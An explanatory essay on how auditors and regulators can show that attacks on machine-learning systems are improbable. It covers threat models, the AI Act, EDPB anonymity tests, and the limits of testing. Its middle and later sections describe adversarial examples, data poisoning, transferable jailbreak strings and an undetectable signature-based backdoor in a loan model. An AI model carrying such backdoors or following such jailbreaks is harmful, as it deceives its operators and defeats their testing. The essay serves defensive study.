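# Showing that a successful attack on a machine-learning system is unlikely under operating conditions

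## What does the requirement ask for, and where does it come from?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Organisations use such systems to recognise faces, screen job applications, find defects in factory parts and answer questions in ordinary language. Attackers may want a system to give a wrong answer, such as a false match at a border gate, to reveal the data behind its answers, or to provide help that the developer meant it to refuse. A successful attack is a deliberate act that makes the system do something its provider has claimed it will not do, judged by a criterion that the testers set before they began. Nobody can promise that every attack on a complex system will fail, so laws and audit schemes tend to require only that the system withstand attacks reasonably well, or that success be improbable, under its operating conditions.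 These are the inputs, surroundings, access rules, limits and human supervision under which people use the system.

### Trained models and the attacks on them

In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that a reviewer can read line by line, but a trained model contains no such rules. In supervised learning, which is common in industry, developers collect inputs paired with the right answers and choose the general form of a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An algorithm then changes the parameters until the function's answers come close to the right ones. Anyone with access to the finished model can trace each step of its arithmetic, but there are too many steps for a person to follow the decision as a whole. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) considered a formal proof of correctness impossible and saw little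 use in trying to interpret the program itself. Their auditors therefore examine the data and algorithms that produced the model.

The attack that matters most for classifiers alters the input. The attacker takes something the model handles correctly, say a photograph, and changes it slightly so that the answer comes out wrong; the altered photograph is an adversarial example. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

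max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the right answer, f the model and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition on the right keeps the size of the change below a limit ε, so that a person would hardly notice it. For images, researchers often set ε at 8/255. If they measure size by the largest change to any one pixel value, each value can move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained on the same data, so keeping a model's internals secret gives only limited protection.

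Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants material in the training data, for instance so that the finished model reacts to a hidden trigger. This doesn't require a break-in. Schweighofer and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and others, who showed that an attacker can cheaply buy web domains from which large public datasets draw their images, and then replace the images. In a privacy attack, the attacker wants the training data itself. Researchers have reconstructed individual training examples from generative models under certain conditions. A subtler variant, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but even that can be damaging if the set consists of patients with one disease.

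Language models accept instructions as text, so an attacker may also be able to word a request to get dangerous help from a model that its developers trained to refuse. This is commonly called a jailbreak. In 2023, Andy Zou and others found strings of text that jailbroke small, openly available models. The same strings also worked on large commercial models that outsiders could reach only through a public interface.

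### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, began work in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz on a catalogue for auditing machine-learning systems. The 2021 version groups about 200 requirements under secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data protection. Auditors review the documentation, interview the people responsible and inspect technical records. If the findings are good enough, TÜV AUSTRIA issues a certificate valid for three years.

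Adversarial attacks are a small part of the requirement. In their summary of the functional requirements, Winter and colleagues list them last among the things to examine when inspecting a model's quality, after stress tests, learned biases and unusual cases. The summary gives no maximum success rate for attacks. Elsewhere in the same white paper, they count robustness against attacks among the open challenges for certification as a whole.

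The scope of the 2021 catalogue limits the requirement further. Winter and colleagues sort applications into four criticality levels by the worst consequence of a failure, and the catalogue could be used to certify only the lower two, where any harm to living beings is limited and temporary. Losing control of the system to malicious attackers is one of their examples for level three, so the scheme excluded the applications for which demonstrating resistance would be most useful. The auditors also assumed that the data a system receives in use would follow the same distribution as the test data until recertification, which is reasonable for a production line but not for a system under attack, since an attacker has every reason to violate that assumption.

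By 2025 the catalogue was based on a clearer statistical idea, which Schweighofer and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. The developer first defines the application domain, which covers the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure that would let someone else draw independent samples. The developer then sets minimum performance requirements, for example that the system decide correctly in at least 99% of cases. Finally, a statistical test on fresh samples shows whether the system meets them. The risk of adversarial attacks is one of the considerations that Schweighofer and colleagues want developers to turn into measurable requirements at the second stage. Their list of typical audit findings suggests that developers often fail to do this, since it includes companies that had not considered malicious users at all.

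For adversarial examples, the 2025 catalogue adds a three-step procedure. The first step is to assess the attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker could reach the model. This usually requires a meaningful measure of distance between inputs, so that the auditor can say how severe an alteration is. The second step covers the possible defences and whether they are feasible. In the third, testers run state-of-the-art attack algorithms suited to the application and the model. If the developer has installed a particular defence, they also measure how much robustness it adds.

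This is a real advance on one item in a list, but the three steps prescribe work without setting a result that the system must reach. A developer could carry out all of them and find that attacks succeed half the time. Whether the system then fails depends on a minimum requirement that somebody has to set for that application. The steps also cover only altered inputs, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave poisoning, privacy attacks and the misuse of language models to future work. They also state that the certificate is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the official conformity assessment under European law.

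### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses in education, employment or law enforcement, and systems that serve as safety components of regulined products such as medical devices. Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list covers much more than the three steps in the Austrian catalogue.

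Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the word "appropriate" in the Act as an admission that complex models cannot resist every attack. No provider can foresee every kind of attack, and attackers adapt to defences, so even protection against a known attack is never complete. On this reading, the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, given the system's purpose and the state of the art. They also note that neighbouring paragraphs require a system to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. They infer a slightly lower duty for attacks, because a provider has less control over outsiders than over its own product. That inference rests on a small difference in wording, and guidelines or standards may yet settle the matter differently.

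European lawmakers left the detail to technical standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Those standards, including the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, are late, so lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to those that belong to regulated products. Providers may also keep selling a type of system that reached the market before the relevant date if they leave its design unchanged, so some high-risk systems may stay outside Article 15(5) long after it takes effect.

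The same regulation added a prohibition whose explanatory text comes closer to a probability. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator is not banned if its provider has adequate safeguards, which recital 12 describes as safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of such output. The provider must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. Recitals are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. Recital 12 covers demonstration, likelihood and an attacker of limited means, but it does not define "sufficiently".

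### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law contains the most exacting wording. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, answered the Irish authority's question about whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. This matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. The Board held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model was not designed to reveal it, so authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

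Under the test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant" for any person whose data was used in training. The assessment must cover all the means that the model's operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data and procedure, the context in which the operator releases the model, the available technology, and what other information an attacker could obtain and how much time and money that would take. Authorities should also consider people who were not meant to have access.

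The words "for any person" make the test stricter than it may look. Even if testers recover only one training record in a million, the model fails for the person in that record if they have an unusual name and the model repeats their details whenever a user asks. The EDPB does not attach a figure to "insignificant", and its wording varies a little. A few paragraphs before the test in the opinion, the EDPB tells authorities to look for sufficient evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted with reasonable means, which sounds more absolute. Webinar slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) use "very unlikely", which sounds less absolute.

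### Resilience, likelihood and the missing number

Article 15(5) requires resilience, while the EDPB's opinion and recital 12 require a low likelihood. This difference affects the evidence a provider needs. A provider can argue for resilience largely by listing the attacks it considered and the defences it chose, and explaining why those defences are appropriate. A likelihood, however, is a quantity, and it is undefined until someone specifies what the attacker can do and whether the chance is per query, per attacker or per year. The EDPB insists on considering each individual person, but the documents otherwise leave most of this open.

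None of these wordings gives a number for attack success. The numbers in the Austrian catalogue concern accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which the minimum requirement is 90% and the system classifies 94 of 100 test samples correctly. If its true accuracy were only 90%, the probability of a result at least this good would be 0.117, which is too high to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. With 188 correct out of 200, the same proportion, the probability falls to 0.032 and the system passes. It would be convenient if the same procedure could be used for attacks, with "resisted the attack" in place of "classified correctly".

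The trouble is that an accuracy test draws inputs at random from the application domain, so it estimates an average in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The attacker in the optimisation problem above is looking for a maximum. Suppose a face-recognition gate works perfectly except that it opens for anybody wearing spectacles with a particular printed pattern. If ten thousand ordinary travellers pass through during the test and none of them wears the pattern, the measured accuracy is 100%. It would stay at 100% after another ten thousand such travellers, even though an attacker who knows the pattern can get through every time.

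A system can therefore have high, carefully measured accuracy on random samples and still be vulnerable to an attack that always works. Testers can instead search deliberately for inputs that break the system, as the third step of the catalogue prescribes. If they find one, they know the system can be broken. Finding none may mean that the system is hard to attack or that they searched badly, and they can't determine which with the calculation used for the 200 samples.

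## What must be specified before the claim can be tested?

Testers trying to break a system need to know what would count as breaking it and which methods they may use, and a word such as "resilient" specifies neither. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who calls a system robust must say which aspect of its performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on how the system is used, so it can be robust in one setting and fragile in another.

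*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting a general concern such as "lack of robustness" into smaller ones until each yields a verifiable requirement, meaning a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. Its example is a driverless regional train, for which fog and heavy rain matter a great deal, though they are irrelevant to a vehicle that never leaves a factory building. Unlike weather, attackers adapt to a system's defences, so a requirement about attacks must also describe the attacker.

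Consider an automated border gate. A traveller puts a passport on a reader, a camera photographs the traveller's face, and a model computes a score for how closely the face resembles the passport photo. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold. "The gate must resist impostors" is the vague requirement. A version that a test could refute would be:

*An attacker who has no access to the model, uses worn or printed disguises costing less than €500 and may try three times per visit gets through as someone else in fewer than 1 in 1,000 visits.*

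### The parts of a threat model

Most of that sentence is a threat model, which states the assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Under the vague version of the claim, a supplier could dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic could refute the claim by bribing a technician.

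The claim covers only impersonation. It does not cover an attacker who wants to avoid a match, perhaps because their face is on a watch list, or one who wants to jam the gate for everyone. The claim also applies to the whole gate, not just the face-matching model inside it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Xiao and others in which a system's own preprocessing step turned one picture into another. The model labelled the new picture correctly, so a test of the model alone would have found no error even though the attack had succeeded.

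Testers also need to define what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the gate opens, but an officer beyond it notices the disguise and calls the traveller back. The attack succeeded if the claim is about the gate alone, but failed if the operating conditions include officers. Either definition can be reasonable if the testers choose it before the first visit.

Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, and access is what the attacker can do with it. Researchers usually describe both with one of two labels, "white-box" for access to a model's internals and "black-box" for access only to its inputs and outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that these labels were used for quite different attackers. In one paper a white-box attacker knew the training data, in another the attacker did not,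 and a third paper called much the same attacker "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and whether the attacker can read or change it.

For the gate, "no access to the model" might mean only that the attacker has no copy of its parameters, or it might also mean that they can't practise on a gate of the same type or see the similarity score. Seeing the score helps an attacker a lot. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, they know that their last change to the disguise helped. Without the score, they can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, because the gate stays shut after both.

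An attacker's budget includes time, skill and money, and it is easy to measure the wrong one. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages, fake websites built to steal passwords, so that seven machine-learning detectors would miss them. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they sent. The winning pair sent 320, and the contestant in third place, who worked alone, sent 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found from the submission records that the third-placed contestant had finished on day 12 and the winners on day 42, the last day. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, but probably with a script that took little effort. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only that team. The €500 limit at the gate is also incomplete until somebody decides whether it includes a skilled mask maker's wages.

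An attacker's chance of getting through depends on the number of tries allowed per visit. If each try succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through within three tries would be 1 − (1 − p)³. With p = 1/1,000, that is about 3 in 1,000 visits, three times the limit. Real tries aren't independent, since a disguise that has just failed will probably fail again, although the attacker may also learn from the failure and adjust it. Testers should therefore run whole visits instead of extrapolating from single tries. The claim also doesn't specify how often an attacker can come back. If the chance is exactly 1 in 1,000 per visit and visits are independent, someone who makes 700 visits has about an even chance of getting through at least once.

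### Three meanings of "unlikely"

Even when the threat model is complete, "unlikely" can refer to three quantities. The accident rate is the chance that a random visit in normal use triggers the failure, for example because a traveller has picked up a spouse's passport by mistake. The attack success rate is the share of visits by the attacker in the threat model that succeed. The incident rate is the number of successful attacks in a period, so it depends on both how many people attack and how often they succeed.

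A hypothetical example shows how far these can diverge. Two airports each handle 10 million ordinary visits a year. At each airport, travellers present the wrong passport by mistake in 1,000 of those visits, and the gate opens for 1 in 10,000 of those travellers, so each airport has an average of one accidental admission every ten years.

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate, per ordinary visit | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
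| Attack success rate, per attacking visit | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Attacking visits per year | 2 | 10,000 |
| Expected number of impostors admitted per year | 0.4 | 5 |

Airport A's gate misses the required standard by a factor of 200, but nobody could have known this from its very low accident rate. Airport B's gate lets in more than twelve times as many impostors, even though it meets the standard, because far more people try to get past it.

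Random trials can miss even an accidental failure if it is rare enough. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of that system have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

The border-gate claim is about the attack success rate. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and p(a) the chance that a visit using attack a succeeds, given the usual variation in lighting, pose and so on. The claim is then:

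max over a in A of p(a) < 1/1,000

The claim concerns the maximum success rate over all permitted attacks because the attacker chooses the attack, as in the optimisation problem for adversarial examples. The attacker can pick the disguise and, unless the threat model excludes it, steal the passport of somebody who already looks like them. Testers can refute the claim by finding a single permitted attack with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 or more.

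Officials often care most about the incident rate. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and there is no harm at the gate unless an attacker comes. But auditors seldom have the data to estimate how many attackers will come. Impostors who get through leave no record, and those who fail look much like honest travellers rejected by mistake. Public records are little help. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, but the search terms "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned only two and six results, respectively. Past frequencies can also mislead, because attackers respond to success. If people learned that a certain mask opens Airport A's gate one time in five, the number of attacking visits would rise above two.

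Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, do not estimate how often anyone will attack. They assume that an attacker in the right position can try repeatedly. They rate the feasibility of each attack technique from 0 to 3, using documented evidence of the system's security controls, and state that the rating is neither a probability nor a forecast. An auditor of the border gate can likewise test the attack success rate and leave the number of attackers to the border police, who may have intelligence about it.

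### Kerckhoffs' principle

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, arguing that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. They see no justification for testing against an attacker unaware of the defence, since resisting one is the bare minimum.

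A secret is still acceptable if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every decision meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

On this principle, the attacker at the gate knows the manufacturer, the type of algorithm, the threshold and the checks for masks, but has no copy of the model's parameters. If the parameters leaked, a supplier who had installed the same model in 300 gates couldn't replace it overnight. An attacker may not even need a copy, since adversarial examples often transfer between models. A careful auditor would therefore also attack the gate with full access (a white-box attack), to learn how much of its resistance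 depends on secrecy. A system that really withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

### Realistic attackers or the worst case

Critics of worst-case testing think researchers have spent years defending systems against attackers who barely exist. Many white-box attacks compute a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would alter the model's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of gradient use in real attacks on a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain, and the researchers inspected about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had restyled company names, blurred or cropped logos, or left the names out. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades, and none requires a gradient. On this view, real attackers weigh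 the effort and money an attack takes against what they expect to gain, and choose the method that takes the least.

Attackers have to get past other defences as well as the model. At Facebook, for instance, spammers face four layers of checks, the first of which looks for automated behaviour. They usually can't tell which layer stopped them.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine a published attack on a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The assumed attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the detection model, and Eykholt and colleagues ask how such a person would have obtained it. Even the version with partial knowledge seems to assume too much, since the attacker must know about 24,700 of a week's access requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. Someone with help from the hospital's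 technical staff could get that information, but could also bypass the detector entirely. Eykholt and colleagues think that accepting such generous assumptions about attackers does damage, because reviewers then expect a defence to be almost perfect against an attacker with unrestricted access. In their view, this gives researchers little reason to develop practical measures, such as spotting the unusual queries that come before an attack.

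Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that a lack of reported attacks means little if nobody can recognise them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) concede that it is extremely difficult to prove whether a page was made by computing gradients or by educated guessing. When they presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* at a conference, they said of the title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also contained only inputs about which the detector was uncertain, so a page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the analysts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends their argument to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the lack of real cases, so it is not independent evidence.

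An attacker does not need gradients to search systematically, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same procedure as in a gradient attack, but tries random changes to a malicious file and keeps the best one. Limited knowledge may also be less of a handicap than it sounds. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves cite Song and Mittal, who found that black-box attacks came much closer to white-box attacks in accuracy than earlier estimates had suggested.

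The two sides partly agree. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. They object when reviewers reject a defence merely because its designers assumed a less knowledgeable attacker, if that attacker is the more likely threat. They also accept as legitimate a useful distinction drawn by one of their reviewers, that a defence is worth having if it holds against attackers who can only send queries, but not if it works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing.

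For the border gate, this suggests assuming that the attacker knows the full design but has only the access that the operating conditions allow. Testers need evidence that the conditions really enforce those limits. Considering what real attackers might do also adds attacks to the test. Somebody who wants to cross a border illegally may simply borrow a cousin's passport, and testers who only optimise printed patterns would miss that.

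### Who draws the limits

Every limit in a threat model makes the claim easier to satisfy. Suppose that disguises costing less than €500 succeed in 1 in 2,000 visits, while a €600 silicone mask succeeds in 1 in 3. A claim limited to disguises under €500 would be true but useless to a border agency whose opponents can find another €100. Research conventions make this problem easy to overlook. Under the rules Carlini and colleagues set out, an attack outside the stated limits is worth publishing but does not count as breaking the defence. This is fair to the defender, but a criminal has no reason to stay within those limits. Gruss notes in *Every Threat Model is Wrong* that a model more pessimistic than reality would normally be safe to rely on, but an adversary can step outside it and attack the system differently. Testers can check for this by going slightly beyond each limit, with the €600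 mask or a fourth try, and reporting how sharply the success rate rises.

Nobody can test every attack, however, so some have to be left out. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that automates much of this selection. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about what that person could do. FRAME converts the answers into feasibility factors between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors that each attack needs. An attack that depends on three conditions, each with a factor of 0.5, gets 0.125. FRAME removes any attack with a factor of zero, and uses special rules to remove other infeasible attacks. For example, if the attacker sees only the system's final decision, it removes white-box attacks and those that need confidence scores. It then combines the feasibility of each remaining attack with success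 rates from published research and the severity of the consequences to give a risk score from 0 to 10.

At the border gate, these rules would remove poisoning if the attacker couldn't touch the training data, and score-based attacks if the attacker sees only whether the gate opens. Attacks that need only the decision would remain. This is a sensible way to sort attacks, but a single mistaken zero can wrongly remove one. An owner might enter zero for access to the similarity score without knowing that a technician's screen displays it. Testers could also read the removal of white-box attacks too broadly, because an attacker can still run one on a similar model of their own and bring the resulting disguise to the gate.

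FRAME also scores attacks relative to one another. It rescales feasibility between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attacks, so the easiest attack on a very secure system gets the same feasibility value as the easiest attack on an insecure one. Shapira and colleagues designed the scores to rank risks, and an auditor can use them to decide what to test first, but not to show that any attack is improbable.

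FRAME relies on the owner's answers because the owner knows the system, but an owner who wants a certificate benefits from listing few attacks. Schnitzer and colleagues propose that safety engineers, AI specialists and experts in the field of use choose the relevant concerns together. Tamponi and colleagues want the relevant risks listed in standards for each field, which would leave providers less room for arbitrary choices. Certification schemes that grade attackers in fixed levels also leave less of the decision to the supplier.

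For the gate, the border agency could reasonably set the goal, the criterion of success and the figure of 1 in 1,000, since it has to deal with the impostors. The supplier would describe the components and every point of access to them. The auditor could add attacks and would ask for evidence whenever the supplier wanted to exclude one. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) places such decisions at the planning stage, when developers define the expected inputs and the robustness that the system needs against malicious ones. The parties should agree on the limits before the first attack at the latest. Otherwise the supplier can wait for the results and propose a cost limit just below the price of the cheapest disguise that worked.

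## Can testing show that no attack exists?

Suppose the border agency, the supplier and the auditor have agreed on the claim about the gate. Two experienced testers then spend three weeks trying to get through as somebody else, and every attempt fails. A test in which no attack succeeds is called a null result. The supplier would like the auditor to conclude that no permitted attack works. A single disguise that worked often enough would have refuted the claim, but it is much less clear what failing to find one shows.

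### Herley's argument

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation can show that a system is secure, if "secure" means that it will avoid bad outcomes. If an impostor gets through a gate, the gate is not secure. If no impostor has got through, one still might at any time in the future. Defining security instead as the absence of attacks that could succeed doesn't help, because nobody can observe that something cannot happen.

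Herley then argues that no observation can refute a claim that a protective measure is necessary for security. A vendor of infrared mask detectors, for example, might say that every secure gate has one. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a secure gate without a detector, but nobody can show by observation that a gate is secure. The claim that a detector is sufficient, however, can be refuted by a single impostor who walks through a gate with a detector.

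People easily confuse the claim that a defence is sufficient with the claim that it is necessary, because the same observations support both. A random password of more than 40 characters is surely enough to resist guessing, but this does not show that shorter ones fail. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

As a result, security advice accumulates, since a new attack can justify another measure but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. For example, someone who followed the advice to give each of 100 accounts its own random password of moderate strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

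The vendor could instead make the weaker claim that detectors improve security. If gates with and without detectors then let in the same number of impostors, the vendor can reply that nobody has tried a mask yet, that attackers found an easier way in, or that such attacks are too rare to affect the comparison. These replies may be right. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

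### Claims that evidence can refute

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. If the conditions hold and the difference does not appear, the claim is false. The conditions have to be precise. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is useless because the vendor can always say that the attackers in the test weren't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare such wording to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. A Scotsman who takes sugar can't refute that claim while "true" remains undefined.

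The claim about the border gate meets Herley's standard. It specifies the attacker's access, budget and number of tries, and it concerns a rate per visit rather than an unlimited period. It is also a claim that the gate's design is sufficient to keep this attacker's success rate below 1 in 1,000.

A claim that evidence could refute may still be false even if it has survived every test so far, because it covers all permitted disguises and the testers tried only some of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar point about cryptography in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a reply to Herley. He called Herley's argument "both true and not true", but mostly true. Cryptographers can show how an algorithm is insecure, or report that many clever people have spent a long time failing to break it, but they don't know what a cleverer person with more time would find.

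Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that testing cannot establish a universal claim, and draws on Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to suggest how to make progress anyway. Popper thought that scientific theories advance through refutation, and Lakatos argued the same about mathematical theorems. Developers protect a system with some technique and then look for evidence against it. When they find a successful attack, they repair both the system and the technique that failed to prevent it, so that the technique can deal with the most general version of the attack. Then they repeat the process. For example, if a paper mask opened the gate, the supplier should deal with paper masks in general, rather than only teach the model to recognise that one, and find out why its own tests had missed them.

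Some counterexamples reveal that a requirement was missing. In 2018, Google introduced an Android tool for cropping images. In 2023, researchers found that the part a user had cropped away, which might include a credit card number, was still in the file. A test could have caught this only if somebody had thought to check for it.

Böhme's procedure improves a claim, but it doesn't show when the claim has become true. For formally verified software, the procedure repeats until attackers stop finding counterexamples, which may only mean that they ran out of ideas. Böhme also warns that a system may look secure merely because nobody has had a good reason to attack it.

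### Too many inputs to try

If a model accepted only a few thousand different inputs, testers could try them all and settle the matter. Even very small images are far beyond this. CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs common in research, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image has 3,072 values, and each value has 256 possible levels. The number of possible images is:

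256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸

Most of these look like random noise, and testers looking for adversarial examples can limit themselves to slightly altered versions of a real photograph. If each value may move by at most 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, or fewer if it is already close to the lowest or highest level. That leaves up to:

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Even if the limit were a single step in either direction, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of this small photograph. The camera at a border gate takes much larger pictures, and the attacker can also vary the disguise, the pose and the distance from the lens.

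Testing can't show that no attack exists, because a failed search rules out only the inputs that were tried. Attackers often find an adversarial example within a few thousand steps by following the gradient. Testers can run the same search, but it may get stuck near a weakness without reaching it. For some models, a mathematical proof can cover every alteration of a photograph within a set limit, which no series of trials can do.

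Ordinary software has the same difficulty. Böhme describes Suricata, a program that detects intrusions into computer networks. Developers had tested it with automatically generated inputs for years, but only a careful manual audit found a one-line error that an attacker could have used to disable the program.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that black-box testing can fail however clever the search is. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loan applications, and the company secretly adds a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can then get an application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

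The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature check to the model, using one part of each application as the message and another part as a possible signature. On an ordinary application the check fails, and the system returns the original model's answer. If the signature is valid, the backdoor gives whatever answer the company wants. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and backdoored models give different answers.

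Let h be the honestly trained model and h̃ the backdoored one. Let A be any efficient test that sends inputs to a model, reads the outputs and finally accepts or rejects the model. The theorem states that, for every fixed power c,

|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]| < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. Here n is the security parameter, which roughly corresponds to the length of the key, and "efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In practice, the test gives the same verdict on both models. If h had no adversarial examples at all, the bank's testers would get a null result for h̃ too, even though someone with the key could turn any input to h̃ into an adversarial example.

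The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of everyday cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, the theorem holds for every training procedure, but it requires a dishonest trainer. It is not evidence that honest developers' models contain backdoors, and it does not show that ordinary adversarial examples are hard to find.

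The general theorem also applies only to black-box tests. Someone who can inspect the model may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but would still need the key to trigger it. Their proof that a backdoor can escape even white-box inspection covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors for deep networks that no algorithm can detect, whatever its computing power.

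Attackers who can only poison the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on training examples. If training on labelled examples can install a trigger rule, a defender can recover the rule by repeating the same training. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some inputs that set off the backdoor. Testers who have seen only null results don't have any such inputs.

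An owner can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of the input cancels the effect of small changes. The owner has to know how large the attacker's changes can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

How much the theorem matters for the border gate depends on the threat model. An impostor with no connection to the people who trained the model won't have the key, so the claim about that impostor could be true even if the gate has a backdoor. If the agency is worried about a corrupt supplier, the threat model has to include one, and black-box testing alone then cannot be enough.

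### Defences that passed their designers' tests

The backdoor theorem describes a deliberate deception. Most of the null results that have misled researchers in practice had more ordinary causes.

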